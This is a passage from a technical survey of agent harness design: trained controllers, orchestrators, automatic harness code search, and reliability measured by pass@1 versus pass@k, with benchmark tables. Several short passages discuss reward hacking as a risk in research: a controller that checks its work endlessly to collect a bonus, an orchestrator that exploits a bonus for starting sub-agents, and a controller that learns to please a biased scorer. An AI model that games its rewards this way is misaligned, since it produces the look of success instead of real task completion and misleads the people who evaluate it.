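Giving the controller a small bonus whenever it checks its work would be simpler, but it can make checking more rewarding than completing the task. Yi and Song show this with a task that allows one decision, where submitting gives a return of 1 and checking gives a return of 0. If the bonus for checking is greater than 1, the best policy is to check, and the task fails every time. Real bonuses would be smaller, but they still encourage unnecessary checks whenever the bonus exceeds the return lost by making one.

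Some intermediate rewards don't change the ranking of policies. If Φₜ(s) is any score for being in state s at step t, set to zero at the end of the run, then the harness can add a reward of Φₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ) at each step. Over a whole run the intermediate scores cancel, so the total reward is G − Φ₀(s₀). The ranking stays the same because Φ₀(s₀) depends only on the starting state. Yi and Song used no intermediate rewards in their experiments.

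Moonshot trained its orchestrator, Agent Swarm, with one bonus that encouraged parallel work and another that discouraged pointless parallel work. Zhang notes that Moonshot reduced both to zero during training, and argues that an orchestrator will later exploit the same bonus that gets it to start sub-agents early in training.

### Large gains in three settings of eight

Yi and Song tested the controller on six task types of their own and on adapted versions of two public benchmarks: DB-Bench, which involves questions about databases, and the retail part of τ-bench. Each of their own task types had 80 training tasks and 20 held-out tasks, with different templates and entities in the two groups. The adapted benchmarks each had 16 training tasks and 20 held-out tasks. They trained with three random seeds and ran every held-out task three times per seed, giving 180 episodes per setting.

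The scores below are average rubric scores from 0 to 1, not the share of tasks solved. Changes are in points out of 100, relative to the original harness. "Imitation" copies the stored runs without weighting them, and "forced check" requires a check before every submission.

| Setting | Original → learned | Learned | Imitation | Forced check | Learned runs with a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
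| τ-bench retail | 0.337 → 0.519 | +18.2 | +8.2 | +0.1 | 17.2% |
| DB-Bench | 0.415 → 0.547 | +13.2 | +5.8 | −0.5 | 16.7% |
| Coding | 0.712 → 0.812 | +10.0 | −8.3 | 0.0 | 17.8% |
| Planning | 0.385 → 0.412 | +2.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 6.7% |
| Knowledge work | 0.450 → 0.464 | +1.4 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 5.6% |
| Research | 0.314 → 0.311 | −0.3 | −4.2 | −0.2 | 13.9% |
| Long memory | 0.453 → 0.451 | −0.3 | −5.8 | 0.0 | 10.0% |
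| Several tools | 0.528 → 0.515 | −1.3 | −6.8 | +0.3 | 8.9% |

The average gain across the six controlled task types was 2.0 points, mostly from coding. Without coding, the average would be 0.4 points.

The results have no error bars. Each setting has 20 tasks run nine times each, but runs of the same task are not independent, so the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 180. If the change in score varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average change over 20 tasks would have a standard error of about 7 points. On that assumption, the τ-bench gain would be clearly distinguishable from noise, but the coding gain would not.

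The most consistent change in behaviour was more checking before submission, which rose from 1 to 113 of the 1,080 episodes in the six controlled task types. Almost 90% of episodes still had no check.

Checking alone can't explain the largest gain, which was on τ-bench. The 180 learned runs there scored about 33 points more in total than the original runs, counting a perfect run as one point. Only 31 of the learned runs included a check, so checking could have added at most 31 points. Yi and Song report the other behaviours only for their own task types, so it isn't clear what else contributed.

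Imitating the stored runs alone gained 8.2 points on τ-bench and 5.8 on DB-Bench, nearly half of what the learned controller gained. On these benchmarks, the exploratory harnesses had apparently found better ways of working than the original, and the weighting then improved on the mixture of runs. On the other benchmarks, imitation usually lowered the score. The learned controller beat imitation in all eight settings, which is the best evidence that the weights help.

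Forcing a check lowered performance by 2.3 points in planning and made almost no difference elsewhere. A check helps only if the agent acts on the result. After a failure, the agent revised more often in only two of the six controlled task types, coding and planning, which also had the two largest gains.

The controller was less successful at learning when to stop. In research tasks, it checked more often, but the share of runs submitted too early rose by 25 percentage points and the score fell slightly. This decision is hard to train, and Zhang's survey of 84 works up to May 2026 found no explicit reinforcement learning method for deciding when a team of agents should stop.

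Yi and Song also report a measure called task success, which rose by an average of 2.8 points in the six controlled task types. The measure depends on the threshold for calling a submission premature. For research tasks, the change is −2.6 points at the threshold they chose and +9.6 at a higher one, where every run of the original harness counts as premature. They chose the threshold that gave the smallest average gain.

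### What the scores measure

The same scoring procedure produces both the training returns and the evaluation scores. Outside coding, it combines structural checks with rubric scoring and doesn't use a reference answer. If the scorer gave too much credit to answers that cite many documents, the controller would learn to retrieve more, and the evaluation would count this as an improvement. Testing on held-out tasks wouldn't solve the problem, because the scorer would have the same bias on them.

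The controller can only choose among seven operations, so it has less room to exploit the scorer than a model that writes the answers. But Yi and Song used their own rubric instead of τ-bench's official database comparison, which was available as an independent test. The 18.2-point gain therefore cannot be compared with published τ-bench results.

Some of the coding gain could be credit for testing and checking rather than for better code. Scores on the original coding rubric were already close to the maximum, so Yi and Song recalibrated it. The new version covers safety, cost, testing, checking and whether the code parses. The learned controller checked in 17.8% of coding runs, up from zero, and the share of runs with a test before submission rose by 10 percentage points.

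Forced checking is evidence against the simplest version of this worry. It added a check to every run without changing the coding score, so a check alone can't have earned many points. Credit for testing could still account for part of the gain. The number of additional held-out coding tasks that passed their unit tests would be better evidence than the recalibrated score.

Yi and Song don't name the frozen model or give the controller's size, so it is hard to judge whether a stronger acting model would gain as much. Liu and colleagues call HarnessMDP a particularly close precedent for trainable harness controllers. They conclude that such work shows that learning around a frozen model is feasible but doesn't show that it helps in the changing business deployments they study.

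### A fixed prompt that was hard to beat

HarnessMDP's comparisons also do not include a carefully optimised fixed prompt. *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (Paul, 2026) compared a simpler kind of controller with such a prompt, and the prompt usually performed better.

Paul's system has six settings with three options each:

- prompt style: direct, structured or reflective
- tools: never, when needed or always
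- memory: none, similar successes, or successes and failures
- planning: none, a brief plan, or a plan with revision
- verification: none, a final check, or a check at each step
- step limit: 2, 4 or 6

Six settings with three values each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. People can review every option in advance, and if performance drops, they can trace the drop to a named setting. The system chooses one combination for each task and keeps it throughout, so it works like a one-time router.

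The reward is explicit about costs:

R = w₁·success + w₂·verifier score + w₃·compliance − w₄·unsupported claims − w₅·tokens/1000 − w₆·latency/1000

Paul trained two controllers while the agent worked on tasks. A contextual bandit estimates the value of each combination from features of the task and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. REINFORCE adjusts the probability of each combination according to the reward it brings. The fixed prompt used one sensible combination plus worked examples that an automatic search had selected using the task's verifier. The table shows success rates.

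| Task and acting model | Random choice | Fixed prompt | Bandit | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 7B | 56% | 56% | 64% | 68% |
| Tool use, Claude Haiku | 64% | 96% | 60% | 62% |
| Tool use, Claude Sonnet | 58% | 91% | 60% | 48% |
| Coding, Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 88% | 72% | 76% |
| Coding, Claude Haiku | 94% | 88% | 93% | 95% |
| Coding, Claude Sonnet | 95% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 8% | 4% | 4% |
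| Questions, Claude Haiku | 22% | 39% | 24% | 23% |
| Questions, Claude Sonnet | 34% | 53% | 30% | 30% |

The fixed prompt beat both controllers in seven of the nine rows, often with far fewer tokens. In tool use with Claude Haiku, it used 285 tokens per task, against 680 for REINFORCE. It lost once with Qwen2.5 7B, where each figure comes from only 25 runs, and once in coding with Claude Haiku, where random choice did nearly as well as REINFORCE. Paul summarizes the fixed prompt as matching or beating the controllers everywhere, overlooking these exceptions. More seriously for the controllers, neither beat random choice in more than five rows.

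Paul blames the number of combinations. In the main experiment each controller had 25 to 60 attempts per training run, far too few to try all 729 combinations. A longer experiment with 300 attempts still reached only 61–65% success on tool use with Claude Haiku, against 96% for the fixed prompt. Paul interprets this as slow learning, not a limit on what the controllers could eventually achieve.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The search chose the fixed prompt's worked examples for their effect on success, whereas the controllers could only decide how to use past runs. Even the best of the 729 combinations may therefore be worse than the fixed prompt, however long the training lasts. Paul's practical advice to optimise a fixed prompt before adding a controller doesn't depend on the explanation.

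HarnessMDP avoids the slow start because its controller begins from stored runs and has only seven choices at a time. It is still unknown whether HarnessMDP would beat a fixed prompt with well-chosen examples.

EvoHarness-RL, from August 2026, trains the agent itself, rather than a separate controller, to decide when consulting its workspace is worthwhile. *Harness Annealing* (2026) also trains the acting model, but to work with less external control.

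### Choosing which agent works next

When several agents share a task, the controller must also choose which agent performs the next operation. *GraphMAS* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter router to choose among four frozen 32-billion-parameter specialists for problems about networks of connected items. Accuracy at classifying the items rose from 68.4% with an untrained router to 72.4% with the trained one. Because the specialists didn't change, the gain came from better selection.

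*Training the Orchestrator* (2026) replaces a large prompted model with a trained policy that picks one of 21 agents at each step. Some are language models and others are ordinary repair routines. The tasks are planning problems in a formal language, so software can check whether a finished plan is valid. The policy is trained on the choices made in runs that reached a valid plan. This resembles HarnessMDP's loss with a weight of 1 for success and 0 for failure, but a formal verifier is much harder to satisfy by accident than a rubric.

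Other orchestrators plan the whole job beforehand. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the Conductor, to write a workflow of up to five steps. Each step specifies an instruction, the model that should follow it and which earlier answers that model may read. For one programming problem, the Conductor asked one model to devise an algorithm and a second model, which could read the first answer, to write the code. The Conductor's reward was 0 for a workflow the software couldn't parse, 0.5 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one. Training used 960 problems and 200 updates.

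The Conductor averaged 77.3% on seven benchmarks, against 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single model in its pool. Part of this advantage comes from the pool's variety, since choosing the best single model for each benchmark would have averaged 75.8%. The Conductor gained the remaining 1.5 points by choosing between models for each question and combining their work.

A basic Conductor workflow is fixed before the first model starts, so the Conductor can't react if a step goes badly. Nielsen and colleagues therefore also trained a version that can call itself, read the result so far and write a new workflow. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* is a commercial product based partly on this research. A customer's program calls it as if it were one model, and it internally selects models, delegates work, and verifies and combines the results.

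The orchestrator in *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) chooses the next operation at every turn. It has 8 billion parameters and can call search engines, code interpreters and other language models, including much larger ones. Because it also reasons about the task itself, it is closer to an acting model than a controller. Prompting alone may not be enough to make a model orchestrate well. In the paper's experiments, GPT-5 sent most work to the smaller GPT-5-mini when prompted to orchestrate, while the small model Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5.

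Su and colleagues gave a failed run a reward of zero. A successful run earned more if it was cheap and fast and followed the user's stated preferences, such as protecting privacy by searching local files instead of the internet. They also varied the available tools and prices during training so that the orchestrator wouldn't learn to rely on a single tool. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, it was 2.5 times as efficient as GPT-5 and scored slightly higher, at 37.1% against 35.1%.

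### Giving credit to decisions that depend on each other

Training an orchestrator requires a way to tell which of its choices helped. If it starts a sub-agent and the task succeeds, the record doesn't show whether the task would have succeeded without one. Zhang considers this the main reason it is harder to assign credit for an orchestrator's decisions than for an agent's own work. Assigning credit for a decision not to start a sub-agent is even harder, because there is no work to examine.

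Training only on successful runs doesn't ensure that an agent delegates well. *DynaFlow* (2026) first trained its main agent on a teacher model's runs that ended in correct answers and followed the rules for delegation. The quality of the delegation in these runs still varied, and the trained agent sometimes failed to pass on information or misled the other agents with its own mistaken judgement. *DynaFlow* then used another language model to assess the delegation itself.

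To get better comparisons, *E³-Orch* (2026) tries alternative orchestration decisions within a tree of runs during training. It scores them on performance, cost and whether the plan is complete and executable. This provides some of the missing evidence about what would have happened under a different decision, but it requires more runs.

Even if a controller estimates the effect of each decision perfectly, adding those effects can mispredict the result of changing several decisions together. Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, study an orchestrator that chooses at each step whether to stop or call a worker, which worker to call, and which earlier outputs that worker may read. Suppose, as an invented example, that a writer working alone earns a return of 0.5. Calling a researcher first carries a penalty of 0.1, so the return falls to 0.4 if the writer can't read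 the research. Letting the writer read earlier outputs has no effect if there are none. Making both changes raises the return to 0.7, a gain of 0.2, although their separate effects add up to a loss of 0.1.

Liu and Xiong write the difference in expected return between an old policy π and a new one π′ as an exact sum:

J(π′) − J(π) = J⁽¹⁾ + J⁽²⁾ + J⁽³⁾ + …

J⁽¹⁾ = E[ Σₜ (ρₜ − 1) Aₜ ]

J⁽²⁾ = E[ Σ_{t′<t} (ρₜ′ − 1)(ρₜ − 1) Aₜ ]

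Here ρₜ is the probability of the choice made at step t under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old policy. Aₜ is how much better that choice is than the old policy's average in the same situation. The expectations are over runs of the old policy. The usual training methods optimise J⁽¹⁾, which treats each decision separately. J⁽²⁾ adds the effect of changing two decisions together. Liu and Xiong prove that ignoring these interactions can lose half of the possible gain.

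The method optimises J⁽¹⁾ and J⁽²⁾ together and accepts an update only if fresh runs put the lower bound on the improvement above zero. It found the best possible policy on all three small, purpose-built test problems, while the usual objective failed on two. On two programming benchmarks with lengthened inputs, removing the interaction term lowered accuracy by 7 to 17 points. All workers in the benchmark comparisons used the same 7-billion-parameter model, so the size of the effect with stronger workers is unknown.

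HarnessMDP gives each whole run a single weight. This is less precise, but it increases the weight of two decisions together when a stored run contains both and does well. The combination must already be in the collection, whereas an orchestrator that keeps generating new runs can find others by trying them.

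## Searching for better harness code instead of training a controller

The fixed prompt that usually beat Paul's two controllers came from an automatic search over worked examples. Harness search extends automatic search to the rest of the harness. A program, usually a coding agent, revises the harness's text or code, runs a frozen acting model with each new version and keeps the versions that score well.

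| | Harness search | Trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer optimises | Prompts and program code | The weights of a separate model |
| What happens at each step of a run | Fixed code runs | The trained model reads the situation and makes a decision |
| Feedback | Scores, and often full records of failed runs | Decisions to imitate, or a numerical reward |
| What a person can inspect afterwards | Source code and its version history | A log of decisions, but no readable rules |
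| Added cost during a run | Often close to zero | Extra model calls |

An important difference between training a controller and searching for better harness code is the feedback available. A reward of 0 or 1 contains no information about why a run failed, whereas a coding agent can read the record of the run and look for the cause.

### Reading the records of failed runs

Meta-Harness, released in March 2026, gives a coding agent (Claude Code) a folder with the source code, scores and execution traces of every earlier candidate. The agent chooses which files to read and writes a new harness. The system runs the frozen acting model with this harness on a set of search tasks, then adds the code, score and traces to the folder for the next round. At the end, the developers choose a harness by its score on the search tasks.

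The log of one search shows how the agent used the folder. The search started from Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built improvement on Terminus 2 that scored 64.4%. The first two candidates fixed plausible bugs but also changed the prompt, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. In round three, the agent noticed that both had the new prompt, which told the acting model to clean up after itself. It concluded that the model was deleting files it still needed. With the old prompt restored, the harness with the bug fixes scored 63.3%.

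Three more candidates scored below the starting harness. In round seven, the agent left the main loop alone and added about 80 lines of code that run before the first turn. The code lists the working directory, installed programming languages and available memory, so the acting model doesn't have to use turns to find them. This version became the best candidate.

The agent's diagnosis was sensible, but the scores only weakly support it. They are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests 90 runs per candidate. If so, the first two candidates lost only five or six runs, which could be due to chance.

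Meta-Harness reports tests on three kinds of problem. On text classification, the harness it found scored 48.6%, 7.7 points more than ACE, a system that collects written advice in the prompt. It used 11,400 tokens of context, compared with 50,800 for ACE. On nine datasets not used in the search, it led ACE by 2.9 points. Classification involves no environment, so this result is about choosing good examples for a prompt and provides little evidence about controlling a long run.

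For olympiad-level mathematics, the harness search produced code that picks solved problems from a large collection and adds them to the prompt. Across five models, average accuracy on 200 new problems rose by 4.7 points, from 34.1% to 38.8%. Most of this gain came from retrieval itself, since ordinary keyword search raised accuracy by 3.4 points and a standard neural search raised it by 4.0. The developers describe all five models as held out, but they used one, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the harness.

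On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the new harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a difference of less than two tasks. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores were 37.6% and 33.7%. The developers searched for the harness and tested it on the same 89 tasks. They checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, but that can't remove the advantage of choosing among several candidates the one that scored best on those tasks, partly by chance.

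The clearest result is that the agent wrote better candidates when it had the traces. In the classification search, the median candidate scored 50.0% on the search tasks when the agent had full access, and 34.6% when it had no traces. Even the best candidate written without traces scored below the full-access median. Giving the agent summaries of the traces didn't make up the difference.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (AHE), had the coding agent predict with each edit which tasks it would fix and which it might break. The system checked the predictions in the next round and reverted edits that didn't work. Ten rounds raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 69.7% to 77.0%, again on the tasks used for the search. The resulting harness also raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved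 only two more of the 500 tasks than the starting harness but used 12% fewer tokens.

The agent predicted about half of the tasks that its edits fixed, but only 11% of those that they broke. Being able to read a code change therefore doesn't guarantee knowing its effects, even for the agent that wrote it.

### When a program can check the rules

Illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's losses in a chess competition between language models. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the same model write a Python function that tests whether a move is legal. The harness prompts the model for a move, runs the function on it, and prompts the model again with a warning if the move is illegal.

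The search keeps earlier versions of the code in a tree and picks the next one to revise by Thompson sampling, which usually favours the best version so far but sometimes tries less tested ones. Each version plays in ten parallel games for up to 1,000 steps, stopping at an illegal move or a crash. The model then receives up to five failures and rewrites the code.

One function proposes moves and another checks them. The model revises both functions if the checker approved an illegal move, but only the proposer if the checker correctly rejected it.

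The search took an average of 14.5 rounds in the 32 games that Lou and colleagues examined most closely. In new test runs, the finished code produced only legal moves in all 145 games in the collection, although in the matches between models, slightly under 100% of moves were legal in a few games. Gemini-2.5-Flash with the checker won 56.3% of its two-player matches against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro and lost 38.2%.

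Lou and colleagues also removed the model from play altogether. For 16 one-player games, they searched for code that chooses every move, scoring each version by

H = 0 after an illegal move, and otherwise H = 0.5 + 0.5r

where r is the game's reward, from 0 to 1. The resulting programs earned an average reward of 0.870, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, and cost almost nothing to run. The average hides a mixed result, because the programs won three games, lost five and tied eight. Still, a program that plays this well without a model shows how much of some tasks is routine.

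Business software also has fixed rules. Xu, Wen and Li (2026), in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, present Life-Harness, which looks for repeated failures at the boundary between model and environment and repairs them in four places. For an airline's customer service, the harness can

- add the airline's rules to the tool descriptions before the conversation starts
- retrieve a short procedure for the request, such as what to check before cancelling a booking
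- block a cancellation that meets none of the airline's four conditions
- add the exact refund to the tool's output after a cancellation, or step in when the model keeps repeating itself.

GPT-5.5 writes changes to the harness after reading failed runs of a frozen 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The system then tests the old and new harnesses on the same batch of up to 50 training tasks and keeps the new one only if it scores higher. After six rounds, Xu and colleagues stopped changing the harness and tested it on new tasks from the same environments. They ran Meta-Harness and AHE with the same models, batches and number of rounds.

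| Environment | No added harness | Meta-Harness | AHE | Life-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 16.5% | 35.8% | 89.0% | 88.1% |
| WebShop (shopping) | 29.5% | 42.5% | 39.0% | 45.5% |
| Operating system | 21.5% | 25.7% | 37.5% | 39.6% |
| Databases | 44.0% | 50.3% | 57.3% | 65.0% |
| Airline service | 35.0% | 11.7% | 35.0% | 60.0% |
| Retail service | 48.0% | 33.3% | 45.8% | 63.0% |
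| Telecom service | 25.8% | 50.8% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Average | 31.5% | 35.7% | 56.9% | 64.5% |

Many of these gains are far too large to be due to chance. But a search can also do harm. With Meta-Harness, the agent did worse at airline and retail service than with no added harness. Xu and colleagues designed their four kinds of repair for environments like these and ran the comparison themselves, so the comparison doesn't rank the methods for open-ended work. It does suggest that specifying where to search helps when the rules are fixed.

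The finished harnesses also helped other models. Across 18 open models and eight environments, accuracy rose in 132 of 144 combinations. The strongest models benefited much less, presumably because they make fewer of the mistakes that the harnesses repair. Average accuracy rose by 33 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct but by only 2.8 for GPT-5.5, 3.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.4 for Claude Opus 4.8.

### How good current models are at this work

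Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, compared five frontier models as harness optimisers. Each works as a coding agent on a simple starting harness, tests its changes within a fixed budget and submits one final version. The benchmark then scores that version on hidden tasks by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

g = [E(H⁺) − E(H₀)] / [1 − E(H₀)]

Here E(H₀) is the average score of the starting harness and E(H⁺) is that of the submitted harness. If the score rises from 40% to 70%, g is 0.5, because the optimiser gained 30 of the 60 points available.

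Claude Opus 5 ranked above the other four models, but no model did well on every benchmark. The table shows the best average gain on each benchmark, converted back into a score, next to the score of the best of five existing harnesses, which Ursekar and colleagues ran unchanged.

| Benchmark | Starting harness | Best optimiser | Best existing harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 34% | 78% | 73% |
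| BrowseComp-Plus (research) | 46% | 76% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24% | 45% | 61% |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 0% | 45% | 51% |

On two of the four benchmarks, a freely available harness scored higher than the one the search produced. The Terminal-Bench comparison is uncertain, because the winning harness, OpenCode, scored only 38% when Ursekar and colleagues used it as a starting point for another experiment.

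That experiment measured how gains depend on the starting harness. On GAIA, the average g was 0.310 from a harness that did nothing, 0.163 from one that scored 47.5% and 0.023 from one that scored 59.6%. Terminal-Bench showed the same pattern, with g values of 0.309, 0.132 and 0.019. Since g already adjusts for how much room for improvement is left, good harnesses are harder to improve even relative to that room. In absolute terms, the searches added only about one point to the best starting harness on each benchmark. Large published gains over a bare harness are therefore weak evidence of how much a search would improve a mature product.

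Newer models are better at this. Within the Claude and GPT families, the latest release beat the oldest in every comparison over eight months, so the August scores will soon be out of date.

Ursekar and colleagues also report results that seem to contradict the Meta-Harness result on traces. Only 7 of their 180 optimisation runs requested any full traces, and runs that used a larger share of their actions to read evaluation output tended to gain less. But they didn't control how much each optimiser read. Optimisers could already see which tasks had failed, and may have read more when they were stuck. Meta-Harness's developers tested the effect of traces directly by removing them, which is better evidence of causation, though only for text classification.

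Scores from the search also tended to be too high. In 115 of 162 runs, the submitted harness scored lower on the hidden tasks than the best score seen during the search. Results reported on the same tasks used for the search are likely to drop similarly on new ones.

### Is a generated filter a controller?

AutoHarness's legality checker does the same job as HarnessBridge's action filter. It reads each proposed action, and the harness then carries out the action or sends it back with a warning. No person wrote the checker's rules, and Lou and colleagues describe its definition of an acceptable action as learned.

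The search produces a Python function with no weights of its own, so the checker still isn't a controller in the sense used so far. A programmer can read the function, test it on any position and correct one rule without disturbing the others. If HarnessBridge wrongly rejects a command, its developers can collect new examples and retrain the model, but they can't find and delete the faulty rule.

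Harness code found by search can also act at every step, so timing doesn't distinguish it from a trained controller. The search in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) can produce a harness that inspects the agent's state at any step, returns feedback, or replaces the code the agent submits. Life-Harness can make the purchase for a shopping agent that is about to run out of steps. In effect, this code chooses the next operation, as the controller in HarnessMDP does.

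Searched code can be harder to read than a trained controller. One tool that AHE wrote is 1,364 lines long, and few people would check all of it. Paul's trained controller is easier to follow because it only picks among named settings. Searched code can also call a language model to make a judgement, and reading the code then shows when the call happens but not how the model makes the judgement. *ModHarness-RL* (2026) is a hybrid that uses reinforcement learning with a harness made of "learnable and evolving programs", one to steer the agent and one to compress its context.

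The distinction between generated code and trained weights still helps in deciding how to check a component. The component's effect on the agent depends on where it is placed, so a generated filter needs the same testing as a trained one. But a reviewer can also look for a bad rule in the code, which is impossible with weights.

### Choosing code or weights

The only direct comparison of the two approaches is in the HarnessBridge paper, and it is inconclusive. HarnessBridge scored higher than Meta-Harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with both open models, but Meta-Harness solved 18 more tasks on SWE-bench Verified with GLM-4.7-Flash. Each result comes from a single run, and Wang and colleagues gave Meta-Harness only three rounds of search. In the Meta-Harness paper's own Terminal-Bench search, the first six candidates were all worse than the starting harness, and the best one came in round seven.

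In the same paper's preliminary test of action filters, the learned filter solved about as many tasks as the hand-written rules but used fewer tokens on Terminal-Bench, 2.34 million per task against 4.25 million. Wang and colleagues argue that simple rules can't catch many wasteful commands because those commands are valid. That is plausible, but Terminus 2 used about as few tokens with no filter as the learned filter did, so the rules seem to have added token use that the learned filter avoided.

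Code is the better choice when the rules are explicit, as in board games or airline bookings. A legality check takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time. A trained controller is better when the decision depends on the meaning of a long text, for example whether an old error message still matters or whether an agent has strayed from its task. The critics that Gandhi and colleagues trained are the best evidence for this. Nobody has yet tested whether a harness search with the same budget could match them.

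Harness code found by search can also save tokens, which is HarnessBridge's main strength. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) describes a search for harnesses that use fewer tokens but still solve a minimum number of tasks. On 18 Terminal-Bench tasks used for development, adding an instruction cut token use by about 40% and led to more solved tasks than with the original harness. A version that also compressed the context saved 56%, but the search rejected it because it solved too few tasks.

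The savings can be larger when an agent handles many similar tasks. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a harness with no strategy and has a coding agent turn repeated decisions into ordinary code, so the acting model handles only the parts that require understanding. Compared with a standard tool-calling agent, this reduced model calls by 76–92% and running costs by 74–99%.

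On a set of website tasks, the harness solved about 45% with each of three acting models, which ranged from 4 to 120 billion parameters. The tool-calling agent solved 30% with the largest model and 7% with the smallest. The harness's similar scores across models suggest that its success depended mostly on its code. That code had separate routines for shopping, Reddit and map tasks, so it would probably be much less useful on an unfamiliar website.

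These costs exclude the search itself, and Li and colleagues note that the harness must be used enough to recover that expense. With the largest model on research questions, their harness saved about 12 cents per task. If the search cost $100, it would pay for itself after roughly 860 tasks, provided the websites, tools and rules stayed the same for that long.

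## More reliable success or a wider range of solvable tasks

Most of the gains reported so far are in average success on a single attempt, or pass@1. A better harness can raise pass@1 by helping the agent succeed more often at tasks it already solved some of the time, or by helping it solve tasks it never solved before. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) calls the first effect elicitation and the second expansion.

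Reliability matters most when an agent gets one attempt, as when it processes a customer's refund. The range of tasks an agent can solve matters more when software can check the result, because the agent can try many times and keep an attempt that works. Range also matters when developers collect successful runs as training data, since a task the agent never solves adds no data.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

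If an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, then over N tasks

pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

At k = 1, pass@k is the average of the pᵢ. As k grows, every task with a pᵢ well above zero contributes nearly 1, so pass@k approaches the share of tasks the agent can solve at all.

In a hypothetical set of ten tasks, an agent using the old harness has a 20% chance of solving each one. The new harness makes the agent follow a fixed procedure that works 90% of the time on five of the tasks and never on the other five.

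| Attempts per task | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old harness | 20% | 49% | 59% | 89% |
| New harness | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The new harness more than doubles pass@1, but from the fourth attempt on, the old one solves more tasks.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, define an agent's range at depth T as the set of tasks it can solve at least once in unlimited attempts, each with at most T rounds of interaction. The depth limit matters because some questions need a second search whose wording depends on the result of the first. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't make up for this with more attempts.

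The number of attempts is always limited, so the measured range of tasks an agent can solve depends on that number. An agent with a 1% chance of solving a task has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. A task that looks newly solvable may therefore be one the agent could already solve, but only rarely.

### A small model with a better harness against a larger one

Kim and colleagues used Meta-Harness to search for better harnesses, with Claude Opus 5 proposing up to 40 candidates per search. They compared the selected harness with the original and with a stronger reference, which kept the original harness but used a larger model or more reasoning. On three prediction datasets, they ran each task 64 times. The acting model was GPT-OSS-20B, and the reference used the 120-billion-parameter version.

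| Dataset | Measure | 20B, original harness | 20B, optimised harness | 120B, original harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease (diagnoses) | pass@1 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| | pass@64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| LawBench (criminal charges) | pass@1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| | pass@64 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| USPTO (chemical reactions) | pass@1 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| | pass@64 | 28% | 32% | 35% |

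On LawBench, the optimised small model leads the large one by 16.05 points on a single attempt. The lead is gone by the eleventh attempt, and after 64 attempts the small model has solved 56% of cases and the large model 60%. Chance could explain this final gap, which is only four cases out of 100, but it is unlikely to explain the loss of a 16-point lead.

Most of the LawBench gain was in reliability. The 49 cases that the small model could solve with either harness account for 21.0 of the 25.1 points it gained at pass@1. Its range also changed, as it solved seven new cases and lost four old ones. The new cases contributed 4.6 points, or about 42 successes in 64 attempts each, which is far too many to be luck. On USPTO, the seven newly solved tasks averaged fewer than two successes in 64 attempts, so they are much weaker evidence of a wider range.

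Applying the same search method to the 120-billion-parameter model gave a milder version of the result in the invented example. Its LawBench pass@1 rose from 28.0% to 38.7%, while pass@64 fell from 60% to 59%.

These results partly depend on how much the prompts vary. The models ran at temperature zero, but for each attempt the original harness drew new worked examples and the optimised one rebuilt its memory. When Kim and colleagues used the same memory for all 64 attempts on LawBench, pass@1 barely changed, but pass@64 fell to 53%, the same as with the original harness. Some of the model's apparent range may therefore come from showing it different examples.

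The optimised harness also did worse than the original on three new classification datasets, with pass@64 lower by 6 to 11 points. One likely reason is in its code, which, for datasets with at least 30 short labels, uses a prompt that allows several answers. This suits LawBench, where a case can involve several charges, but one of the new datasets requires exactly one label for each bank customer's question.

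### Hard tasks

Kim and colleagues also tested two kinds of task where the agent acts on an environment, with 128 attempts each. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document, and AppWorld tasks involve operating simulated applications. The optimised harnesses came close to the stronger references overall and sometimes beat them, but on the hard tasks no selected harness beat its reference at any number of attempts.

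| Hard tasks, pass@128 | Original harness | Selected harnesses | Stronger reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B (reference: Qwen3-32B) | 70.7% | 70.7–73.2% | 78.0% |
| AppWorld, GPT-OSS-120B (reference: more reasoning) | 82.5% | 88.9–92.1% | 92.1% |

The percentages imply about 41 hard questions in HotpotQA and 63 hard tasks in AppWorld, so the HotpotQA gap is only two or three questions. But in AppWorld, the better harnesses widened the agent's range by four to six hard tasks, and one of these harnesses matched the reference after 128 attempts.

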